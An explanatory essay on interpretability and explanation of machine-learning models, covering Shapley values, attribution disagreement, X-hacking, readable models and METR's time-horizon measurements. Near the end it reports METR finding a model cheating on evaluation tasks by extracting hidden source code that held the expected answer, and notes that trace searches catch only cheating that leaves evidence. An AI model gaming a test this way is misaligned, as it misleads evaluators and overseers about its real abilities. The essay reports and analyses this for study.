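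One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. They tested its forecasts of 78 conditions on 76,214 people. It forecast schizophrenia surprisingly well and uncomplicated diabetes surprisingly badly. The researchers suspected that the number of diabetes tests in a record was little help in forecasting the disease, because doctors often run these tests at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which would help it forecast a diagnosis but not explain why anyone falls ill. She thinks clinical trials or long-term studies could fill this gap, and that the same network, still unreadable, could then help to explain disease.

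### Moles and faces

Sullivan then compares two image classifiers that work in roughly the same way and are equally hard to read. Esteva and colleagues built one of them to separate melanomas from harmless moles, and claimed that it did so better than dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they decide whether to take a biopsy largely by looking. The link is therefore strong, and Sullivan thinks the network can help a doctor understand why a particular mole needs attention. The training images showed mostly white skin, so this holds only for some patients.

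Wang and Kosinski built the other classifier, which they claim can identify sexual orientation from faces. They used photographs of white American men and women from dating websites, where users had stated their orientation. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, the classifier identified which was gay 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both orientation and the shape of the face.

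The accuracy figures give that theory very little support. As the researchers noted, many of the features that the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures. Hormones in the womb do not determine these. People who are openly gay on a dating site may also differ from other gay people. Sullivan adds that independent research mostly counts against the theory. The network does not help anyone understand how orientation develops, even if it shows that orientation can often be predicted from such photographs, which some critics doubt.

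The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It does not show that opacity is harmless, because Sullivan kept the opacity the same and varied only the evidence. Testing her claim that it is harmless would require comparing a readable and an unreadable model with equally good links. The example of the faces is even some evidence against that claim, since people came to doubt the link partly by finding out which features the network used.

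It is also unclear how much the mole classifier explains. The knowledge that strongly links the model to skin cancer is older than the network and does not depend on it. The network mostly adds a more accurate way to tell which moles are dangerous. That can justify a biopsy, but it does not explain why a mole became cancerous.

### Which premise her critics deny

Sullivan's critics agree that understanding requires a good link between a model and the phenomenon, but they deny that researchers know enough about their networks for opacity not to matter. They first dispute her analogies. A program for factorials may be a harmless black box because we know exactly which function it should compute. Nobody has such a definition for reading handwritten digits. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, and engineers have correct labels for only some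 tens of thousands. Schelling's board is also a poor analogy, because he chose the rule for moving the coins and could reason about it, whereas a network acquires its rules in training.

They also object that Deep Patient's how-possibly explanation shows only how it is possible to forecast schizophrenia from medical records. A how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia itself would describe how people might come to have it.

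The critics' main argument is that a network can be right for the wrong reasons. Unless we know which features it uses, we cannot tell whether they are related to why the phenomenon occurs. Sullivan could answer that this is just link uncertainty. The critics reply that knowing which features a network uses, and how it combines them, is knowledge of the network. On their view, her two quantities are not independent, and she cannot ask for less link uncertainty without also asking for a better understanding of the model.

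That reply seems right, but their proposed remedy is weaker. They suggest that a mathematical guarantee of good performance on new cases would make a network unlikely to rely on misleading correlations. Such guarantees usually assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training data. The model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma could have satisfied such a guarantee, as long as the hospital kept sending those patients to intensive care.

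The two sides partly agree. In a later restatement, Sullivan still calls opacity largely an external problem, that of connecting the model to its target, but she counts the high-level features the model relies on among the things that matter. Both sides therefore want to know whether the classifier relies on the mole or on something else in the picture, though they disagree about how much of this researchers can currently find out. They also mean different things by understanding. Opaque networks provide some understanding if the term includes useful hints and a better grasp of which things occur together, but the critics have the better case if it means being able to say why something happens.

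### Questioning the whole model

Sullivan takes the comparison with Schelling further in *Do ML models represent their targets?* She argues that learned models are highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. In practice, a scientist still needs to know what she may conclude from such a model.

Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, answer that learned models need to be interpreted by a different standard from traditional ones. In a traditional model, every element stands for something. Newton's equations for the Earth and the Moon, for example, have a symbol for each mass and one for the strength of gravity. In a neural network, the effect of a single weight may be positive or negative depending on all the others, and a single unit may respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats'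 legs. Freiesleben and colleagues think it is hopeless to draw scientific conclusions from such elements one at a time, but the network as a whole can still stand for something definite.

What it stands for depends on the penalty used in training. Take a group of students who are alike in every recorded respect, and let μ be their average maths grade. If a network gives the same output c for all of them, then

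average of (y − c)² = variance of y + (μ − c)²

and the error is smallest when c = μ. So an ideal network that minimises squared error gives the average outcome for each kind of case, whatever its weights look like. With a penalty on absolute error, it would give the median.

The researchers' worked example uses the grades of Portuguese schoolchildren, on a scale from 0 to 20. A straight line predicting maths grades from grades in Portuguese has a slope of 0.77, so each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three-quarters of a point in maths. This coefficient is easy to read, but the line predicts poorly, with a mean squared error of 16.0 on held-out students. A neural network using all the recorded characteristics, including age and parents' education, reduced the error to 8.9, compared with 12.4 for a linear model using the same information.

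Their procedure for learning something from the network has four steps. They first turn the scientific question into a specific quantity, here the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.

Next, they work out how to get this quantity from an ideal network. The network's output depends on everything recorded about a student, so they average it over all students with the same Portuguese grade:

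E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P]

where Y is the maths grade, P the Portuguese grade, X everything the network receives and m(X) its output. If three students had 12 in Portuguese and the network gave them 9, 11 and 13 in maths, the answer for a grade of 12 would be 11.

The third step is to do this with the actual network and a limited number of students. Very few had Portuguese grades below 8, so the researchers made six extra copies of the data and shifted the Portuguese grades by up to three points in either direction. They reasoned that such shifts were plausible because teachers mark inconsistently and pupils have good and bad days. The resulting curve rises between about 8 and 17 and is roughly flat elsewhere.

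Finally, they estimate how wrong the curve could be. The network is not the ideal one, and the students are only a sample. By resampling the data and refitting the network, they measured how much the curve varies and drew a band around it, at

estimate ± t × √variance

where t sets the level of confidence. The band is narrow between 8 and 17 and very wide outside that range, and most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than from the averaging. We can therefore be fairly confident that maths and Portuguese grades rise together in the middle of the scale, but the flat ends of the curve may mean nothing.

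Averaging the real maths grades of students with 12 in Portuguese would answer this question more simply than a network. The network becomes more useful when a question involves many variables at once, such as whether the Portuguese grade carries any information about maths that the other characteristics lack. To answer that, the researchers scrambled the Portuguese grades while preserving their relation to the other characteristics, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. The loss was above zero with 90 per cent confidence. This method improves on Breiman's shuffling of the hepatitis variables, which broke their relations to one another.

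The bands are valid only if the estimates are right on average, and models that forecast well often have some bias in exchange for lower variance. Refitting such a model many times shows how much its estimates vary, but not whether they are all off in the same direction. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this tension and recommend methods for correcting the bias.

Their procedure deals with part of the link Sullivan asked for, the part between the network and the population its data came from. The researchers say it reveals only associations, so a school that wants to know whether Portuguese lessons would improve its maths results still needs an experiment or causal assumptions.

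### How much control opacity takes away

Humphreys feared that opaque systems would push people out of the centre of science altogether. Ratti thinks this overstates the danger and tries to say more exactly what scientists lose. Borrowing from a debate about autonomous weapons, he says scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the method responds to the standards their field accepts. The second, tracing, is that somebody can follow how the method reached its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA, meets both conditions because biologists have benchmarks for every step and can say how each step led to the outcome.

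Ratti's main example is cancer research. A biologist who wants to explain a tumour has to identify the molecules involved and how they act on one another. Learned models tend to predict better as they take in more variables, but this makes it harder to match their parts to molecules, and Ratti considers this impossible for the models that predict best. If the biologist only wants to sort tumours into types, she can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements even when the model is opaque, so opacity removes control over only some uses of a model.

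Ratti adds that the many choices people make in building a model give them partial control, however opaque the result. For instance, a team that worries more about missed tumours than false alarms will give more weight to the share of tumours the model finds than to the share of its alarms that are correct. But these choices do not give the team control over what the model learns. It could choose its measure of success carefully and still end up with a classifier that recognises snow. Comparison with laboratory measurements also requires someone to know what to measure, and nobody would know this in Boge's case of an undiscovered property.

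Physicists draw similar distinctions between uses of models. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can follow or approximate its workings, and explainable if they can connect those workings with what their field already knows. A network used as a fast substitute for a slow simulation does not have to be very interpretable, because the simulation already contains the physics, but physicists still have to test it under extreme conditions and explain where it can fail. Gambhir and colleagues think that science almost always needs explainability, and that a discovery also needs interpretability.

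They imagine a program that searches for a formula in gravitational data and returns

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The first term is Newton's potential energy for two masses at distance r, and the second is new. The formula is easy to read, but a physicist working before general relativity would still have to decide whether the extra term was an artefact of the search, a reason to distrust the program, or a sign that Newton's theory was incomplete. Reading the formula more closely would not settle this, so Sullivan is right in this case that the missing evidence lies outside the model.

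Ratti's last concern is that tools influence what scientists want. Molecular biologists have traditionally tried to find mechanisms, but if their best models are good only for classification, they may come to value classification more. This change is not inevitable. Psychologists used Centaur, a model nobody can read, to improve a readable formula, but they had to want such a formula and do extra work to find it.

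## Explaining a model's output: what would make the explanation correct

A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know why the bank's model gave her that score, whereas a biologist can learn from a network without asking why it gave any particular output. If the bank's model is too complicated to read, the engineers can run a separate program on it after training and give her the results as a post-hoc explanation. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in the output, such as six points of risk for debt and four for recent changes of address. The two best-known programs for this are LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained, and SHAP, which calculates Shapley values.

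### How Shapley values divide an output

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for partners to divide what they earn together. Each partner's share is the rise in earnings when they join the business, averaged over every order in which the partners could join one at a time. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats a model's inputs as the partners and its output as the earnings.

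Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in the set S. With d inputs altogether, the formula, as Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give it, is

credit of input i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The credits always add up to the difference between this output and the average output. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

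credit of x1 = ½[v(x1) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(x1, x2) − v(x2)]

The formula does not define v. A model needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose values for the inputs treated as unknown.

### One output, two divisions

Suppose a bank stores two figures for each borrower's debt, x1 from its own records and x2 from a credit agency, and the two always match. Both are standardised, so their averages are 0. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. For a borrower with x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

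The interventional version of Shapley values fills in a missing input with values from borrowers picked at random. If we know only that x2 is 1, it draws x1 from all borrowers, and the expected output is 0. The conditional version, also called observational, draws missing values only from borrowers who match what we know. Everyone with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so the expected output is 1.

| Expected output when we know | nothing | only x1 | only x2 | both |
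|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interventional credits are

x1: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

x2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional ones are

x1: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

x2: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

Both calculations are correct. The interventional credits describe the model, whose output stays the same if an engineer changes x2 and leaves x1 alone. The conditional credits describe the data, in which the agency's figure predicts the output exactly as well as the bank's own.

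A model that returns x2, or one that returns the average of x1 and x2, would give every real borrower the same output as the original model. The conditional version divides the credit equally between x1 and x2 for all three models, because it uses only combinations of inputs that occur. The interventional version gives all the credit to x1 for the original model, all of it to x2 for the second, and half to each for the third. Which version is correct for the bank depends on whether the bank is asking about its model or about its data.

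*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared interventional and conditional values in practice. The interventional values were the better guide for changing a model's prediction. In an experiment on gene activity, where the aim was discovery, the conditional values identified more of the truly relevant genes, at least when most of the model's weights were zero. The interventional values did better when the weights were spread over correlated genes. So the better choice can also depend on how the engineers fitted the model.

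Auditors face the same choice, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs a test for unequal treatment with both versions. Suppose x1 were a borrower's postcode and x2 her ethnicity, and one perfectly predicted the other. The interventional credit for ethnicity would be zero. That would correctly describe the software, which never reads the ethnicity column, but it would not reflect the harm to people whose whole neighbourhood the bank refuses.

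Neither version shows why people default. The conditional version assigns half the attribution to the credit agency's file, but editing that file would not make anyone better able to repay.

### Watson's objections

The philosopher David Watson thinks that much of the disagreement between supporters of the two versions comes from not saying what an explanation is about. This is the first of three objections to the popular methods in his *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (2022). The others are that the methods provide no error rates, and that they give a finished product to people who need to ask further questions.

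Watson's example is Jack, a patient with no symptoms whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. If Jack suspects that the model reached this diagnosis because of his race, he is asking about the model, and interventional measures suit his question. His doctor may trust the model and want to know what in Jack's body points to the disease. She could learn from a program that the diagnosis would have been different if Jack's heartbeat were slower. This may be true of the model even if a slower heartbeat is biologically impossible given Jack's other measurements. For the doctor, Watson recommends conditional measures together with an explicit causal model. The explanation depends mostly on the causal model, as the agency's file shows.

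Impossible combinations can also mislead people who do want to understand the model. Watson cites an example from Hooker and Mentch, in which someone tests the importance of pregnancy by shuffling pregnancy status among patients. The model then has to make predictions for pregnant men. If it does badly on them, pregnancy will seem important even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. Artificial cases also make deception possible. Slack and colleagues used data on reoffending to build a racist classifier that passed fairness audits with both LIME and SHAP.

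The objection about error rates is easiest to see with straight-line approximations. Suppose a model returns x³ − x and we want to explain its output at x = 0. If we fit a straight line to all the outputs between −r and r, its slope is

slope = 3r²/5 − 1

The slope is −0.4 for r = 1 and +1.4 for r = 2. Someone given only the slope would conclude that the input lowers the output in the first case and raises it in the second. Watson says that popular programs do not usually report how large an area their explanation covers or how well it fits there. He would put explanations through severe tests, as Centaur's critics wanted for that model, and he mentions refitting the explanation on resampled data as one way to find out how much it varies.

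His third objection concerns what people do with an explanation. Jack wants to learn about something he can change in his life, while his doctor wants to recognise the next case earlier. Both will have follow-up questions that they cannot answer from a fixed list of numbers. In 2022 Watson found only a few methods that let people ask a model such questions. This supports his first objection, since people often find out exactly what they wanted to know by asking a second question.

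### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods, and 21 had seen such methods contradict each other about the same output. They meant that the methods picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed over whether an input had counted for or against the result. They rarely meant that the numbers differed, because 24 of the 25 thought numbers from different methods were not comparable.

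The researchers devised measures based on these complaints and used them to compare six explanation methods on models trained on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news stories and photographs. For news stories, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when ranking single pixels.

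Reducing sampling error would not have removed all of the disagreement between the explanation methods. The data on defendants had only seven inputs, so the team could calculate the Shapley values from all 128 possible subsets instead of estimating them from a sample. They also ran the other sampling methods until the results settled, but the methods still disagreed.

The methods may disagree because they measure different things. On the defendants, Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the first pair disagreed with the second. Gradient measures the rate at which the output changes as an input changes, and SmoothGrad averages this rate over nearby points. Gradient × Input also takes account of how large the input is, and Integrated Gradients takes account of how far it lies from some baseline.

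These are different quantities even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose a score is 2a + b, and an applicant has a = 1 and b = 5. Gradient gives 2 for a and 1 for b, which ranks a first, while Gradient × Input gives 2 for a and 5 for b, which ranks b first. Both rankings are correct, because raising a by one unit adds more to the score than raising b by one unit, but b makes up more of this applicant's total. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured probably arises this way, though some methods may also be wrong when applied to a complicated network.

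In a second study, 25 people from academia and industry compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was offered and Gradient × Input only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying, because someone who always picks the explanation that fits their beliefs about defendants won't find out when the model works differently.

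The paper also reports that 86 per cent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven had their own rules and five had no method. It is good evidence that the problem existed in 2022, but it cannot show how common the problem was then or is now.

### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

Someone may know exactly what question they want to ask and still choose a method that cannot answer it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are complete, meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function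 of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

A model with one input shows what goes wrong. Take 0 as the baseline and explain the output at x = 1 for three models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

h(x) = x − x²

Both f and g go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. Yet if we increase x slightly from 1, the output of f rises and the output of g falls. The third model, h, returns 0 at both points, so x gets an attribution of 0. But x still matters to h, because increasing it even slightly above 1 lowers the output.

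According to the theorem, this happens in any family of models flexible enough to bend in these ways, including ordinary neural networks. A person who sees only the attributions cannot count on doing better than random guessing about whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the input has any effect nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues mention researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results, but values near zero do not imply this in general.

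The theorem concerns guarantees, so an attribution may still be a good guide for some models, but a reader usually can't tell whether the model in question is one of them. The researchers also found that attributions failed on average, both for randomly chosen polynomial models and on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes.

They advise defining the question and then running the model many times with altered inputs. The bank could test its claim about the applicant's three addresses this way. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have altered the output, so anyone with access to the model can check it by the same method.

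*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and also gives a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups. In the bank's case, a group containing the two debt figures would receive the whole unit of credit under both versions of Shapley values. Grouping removes the disagreement but hides which figure the model uses, which hardly matters for two copies of a debt but matters a great deal for postcode and ethnicity.

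### Choosing a model for its explanation

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model. A bank that has not yet chosen a model could choose one because it likes the explanation. Of the three models that gave every borrower the same output, it could pick the one that uses the bank's own records and then truthfully say that the credit agency's data play no part in the output.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, named the practice of searching for an accurate model that gives a desired explanation. The name comes from p-hacking, the search for a significant result that Yarkoni and Westfall warned psychologists about. They trained an ordinary random forest on each of 23 datasets and noted which input had the largest average Shapley value. A program then searched for other models for an hour. In about a third of the datasets, it found no more accurate model that ranked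 the forest's top input below third. In roughly another third, almost every more accurate model had different top inputs. On a heart disease dataset, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a person's height.

The researchers also wrote a program to search for a model that was accurate and yielded a chosen explanation. On vulnerable datasets, it found one in six minutes on average.

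The experiment is an imperfect measure of deception. The forest ran on default settings, so an analyst who replaced it with a more accurate model might simply be doing a better job. The team also estimated the Shapley values from 100 cases, so some of the changes in rank may be noise. But the main point does not depend on the exact proportions. Each explanation could be correct about its own model and still leave readers with a false idea of what the data support, because nobody told them about the other models. The danger is greatest when several inputs carry similar information, which is also when Breiman's Rashomon effect is strongest.

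As a remedy, *ICML 2025* (2025), from the German research centre DFKI, suggests that analysts publish a histogram of the explanations from all the good models they found, along with a full record of the search. This would be very useful to a scientist, who wants to know about heart disease rather than one particular model. A borrower who was refused a loan also needs to know about the one model that scored her.

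### Explanations as statistics

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of models are summaries, like the mean and the median of a country's incomes. The mean and the median can differ widely without either being wrong. Each summarises something too complicated to take in, and economists know which questions each one answers.

An ordinary statistic reduces a set of data to a few numbers. On one account, a statistic of a function takes a function, a data distribution and a particular case, and returns a few numbers. Shapley values, gradients and LIME's weights all fit this definition, as do error rates and measures of fairness. Calling such a statistic an explanation therefore does not show that it explains anything. To explain something, it needs an interpretation, which on this account means that it makes an informal idea exact and that the connection between the two is clear.

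The p-value is defined as the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the actual ones if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues think attribution methods invite more mistakes, because their inventors seldom say which informal idea the numbers stand for, and "importance" is too vague to settle it.

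One way to argue that a formal definition captures an informal idea is to show that several independent definitions are equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with the idea of a computable function. Attribution methods, by contrast, give different answers. Another way is to list conditions that any good definition must meet and prove that only one definition meets them.

Supporters of Shapley values often argue in the second way. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies a few reasonable conditions, such as that partners who contribute equally receive equal shares and that a partner who never adds anything gets nothing. But these conditions apply only after someone has defined v, so the proof can't determine which of the bank's two debt figures is correct. Both divisions meet the conditions. In the interventional version x2 never adds anything and gets nothing, while in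 the conditional version x1 and x2 contribute equally and get equal shares.

Bordt and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer from the disagreement between methods that attributions lack an interpretation. The disagreement shows that the methods do not all measure the same thing. A single method may still have a clear meaning, as the gradient does. The interventional Shapley value has an exact meaning too, though few borrowers would think to ask how much an expected score changes, on average, as their entries are revealed in random order.

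If they are right, the general standard for interpreting learned models is an old one. People should say which quantity they are reporting, which question it answers and how far off it might be. Watson's demand for error rates is part of this standard, and so is the procedure that Freiesleben and colleagues used to interpret a whole model of pupils' grades.

Applying the standard to models, however, raises problems that statisticians seldom meet. A survey can only describe people who exist, but a model returns an output for any entries, including those of a pregnant man. Someone has to decide whether such outputs count and what an absent input is. The bank's one unit of credit went to different places because of the second decision. The proposal therefore removes the need for a new principle but still requires new rules, most of which it leaves to the people who design each method.

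It also has a practical drawback, because Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations, other than counterfactual ones, to be useful mainly to people trained in data science. That is hard to reconcile with Watson's hope that people like Jack will direct the questioning themselves. Bordt and colleagues also sensibly advise anyone who wants to know whether a model is fair to measure its fairness directly rather than try to infer it from an attribution.

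### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes for important decisions. In 2019 she argued that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be the same model and the original would be unnecessary. She recommended models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or sums of a few meaningful inputs.

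Her argument about faithfulness works best against methods that replace the real model with a simpler one, as LIME does. It is weaker against summaries. An average income leaves out individual incomes, but that doesn't make it unfaithful to the country. But a readable model also lets people answer questions that nobody anticipated. Anyone who can see that the bank's model returns x1 knows that x2 makes no difference, and doesn't need Shapley values.

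The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that philosophers and computer scientists often take this trade-off for granted, although they know of no proof that it exists. It would be hard to prove because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no exact definition. With unlimited data, restricting engineers to readable functions could not raise the best possible accuracy, but it might not lower it either. With limited data, the restriction can improve accuracy, as it did for the debt-only model.

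Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Grote and Buchholz report that she matched its accuracy with three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. Krishna and colleagues also collected relevant figures, because they had to train models before explaining them. The table gives the share of held-out cases that each model classified correctly.

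| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| German loan applicants | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Logistic regression, the only one of the four models that a person can easily read, came first or close to first on both datasets. But for the defendants, the models were predicting the category that COMPAS had assigned, not whether anyone reoffended. The loan test included only 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people. About 70 per cent of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would have done roughly as well as the neural network.

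These comparisons, from 2019 to 2022, show that the black-box models of that time often had little or no advantage on small tables of meaningful inputs. The newest methods were not tested, so the result may not hold for them.

Even Rudin and her colleagues limit the claim to data of this kind. For images or protein sequences, where a single pixel or amino acid means little, the most accurate models have mostly been unreadable. Grote and Buchholz say that researchers can still choose between accuracy and readability without appealing to moral values. Accuracy clearly comes first with AlphaFold, whose predictions laboratories can check afterwards. But this case depends more on values than Grote and Buchholz suggest, because accuracy comes first only once someone has decided that predictions matter more than understanding how proteins fold. For breast scans, Barnett and colleagues built a network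 that compares parts of a new image with typical examples it has learned and shows doctors the comparison. It was nearly as accurate as the best models.

A different reply to Rudin is that readable models may not help the people who use them. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants could follow a simple model's predictions more easily, but they did not make better decisions and were no better at correcting its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues found in 2024 that people with a readable model could become too confident in outputs that were obviously wrong. Grote and Buchholz are cautious about these results because the participants were usually not experts, had little reason to try hard and had never used the models before. Even so, the experiments give reason not to assume that a loan officer will notice an error just because it is visible.

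The abundance of equally good models that makes X-hacking possible also helps Rudin's case. If hundreds of models predict defaults about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one is readable. But if several are readable, the bank can choose the one whose explanation it prefers, so it would still need to publish a record of its search.

A readable model also leaves some questions about importance open. An applicant who knows her score is 2a + b must still decide whether the input that "mattered more" is the one with the larger effect per extra unit or the one that makes up more of her total, but she can work out both answers herself.

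## Two ways of knowing a trained network: statistics of behaviour and internal mechanism

Three rules about a defendant's age and past crimes fit on an index card, but a large language model, which writes text or computer code one word or fragment at a time, has billions of weights. Nobody could learn what it can do by reading them one by one. Researchers study such a network in two main ways. They can give it many tasks, record how often it succeeds and extrapolate the trend, which treats the network as Breiman treated nature, as a box whose inside is unknown. Or they can look inside the trained network for the parts and steps that produce its behaviour, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

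### One year of growth at three speeds

The best-known measurement of the first kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model has an even chance of success. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and time them. They then run the model six times on each task and fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

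chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In January 2026 METR (2026) published *Time Horizon 1.1*, based on 228 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR also estimated how long the best models' horizons took to double, and got different answers depending on how far back the data went. To project a year ahead from Opus 4.5, we calculate

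320 minutes × 2^(365/doubling time in days)

| Data used | Doubling time | Projected horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |

The curve does not show which of these rates will continue, because it contains no information about why models improve. Choosing a rate therefore requires a causal claim from outside the curve. Someone who thinks that a new way of training caused the recent speed-up and can still produce large gains will choose 89 days, while someone who expects those gains to run out will choose a slower rate.

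METR uses an exponential trend because it fits past data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Tiny differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means that the exponential fit is little evidence against one.

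The starting point is also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolating from the low end at the slowest rate gives 10 hours, and from the high end at the fastest rate, 211 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a cut of 60 per cent or none at all.

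METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. All three projections exceed 16 hours, so the tasks they were based on could not have shown which was right.

One of the original paper's main authors warns, in a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, that even the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. A person who works on something for three years normally talks to colleagues and a manager, but METR's tasks included no such exchanges. He stands by the long-run trend but says forecasts are very sensitive to how growth might accelerate. In one forecasting model, changing a single parameter moves the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

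METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, the models produced none that its staff considered useful.

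### What a success rate leaves out

A model's horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success on average, but its chances on individual tasks of that length can differ widely. METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of these results depend on something other than task length that the curve does not include.

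The horizon also depends on the kind of work. The note on the method's limits reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceive screens poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

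Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that extrapolations from METR's data greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The figures support the first claim. A success rate of 46 per cent puts OpenAI's own 50 per cent horizon at roughly two to four hours, whereas METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models months earlier. But METR had already said that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, so his objection applies mainly to people who read the chart as a forecast for all work. His objection, which resembles Hoadley's worry about credit scores, also stays within the statistical approach, because he replaces one sample of behaviour with another that he considers more representative.

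A different problem arises when a model gets the right answer in the wrong way. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating. Finding a hidden answer can earn the same score as solving the problem, but it is no reason to expect success on tasks without one.

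METR's reviewers use automated searches to help them look for cheating in the record of what the model did. This works when cheating leaves traces. Finding a process that leaves none would require looking inside the network.

### Testing a part by swapping its activity

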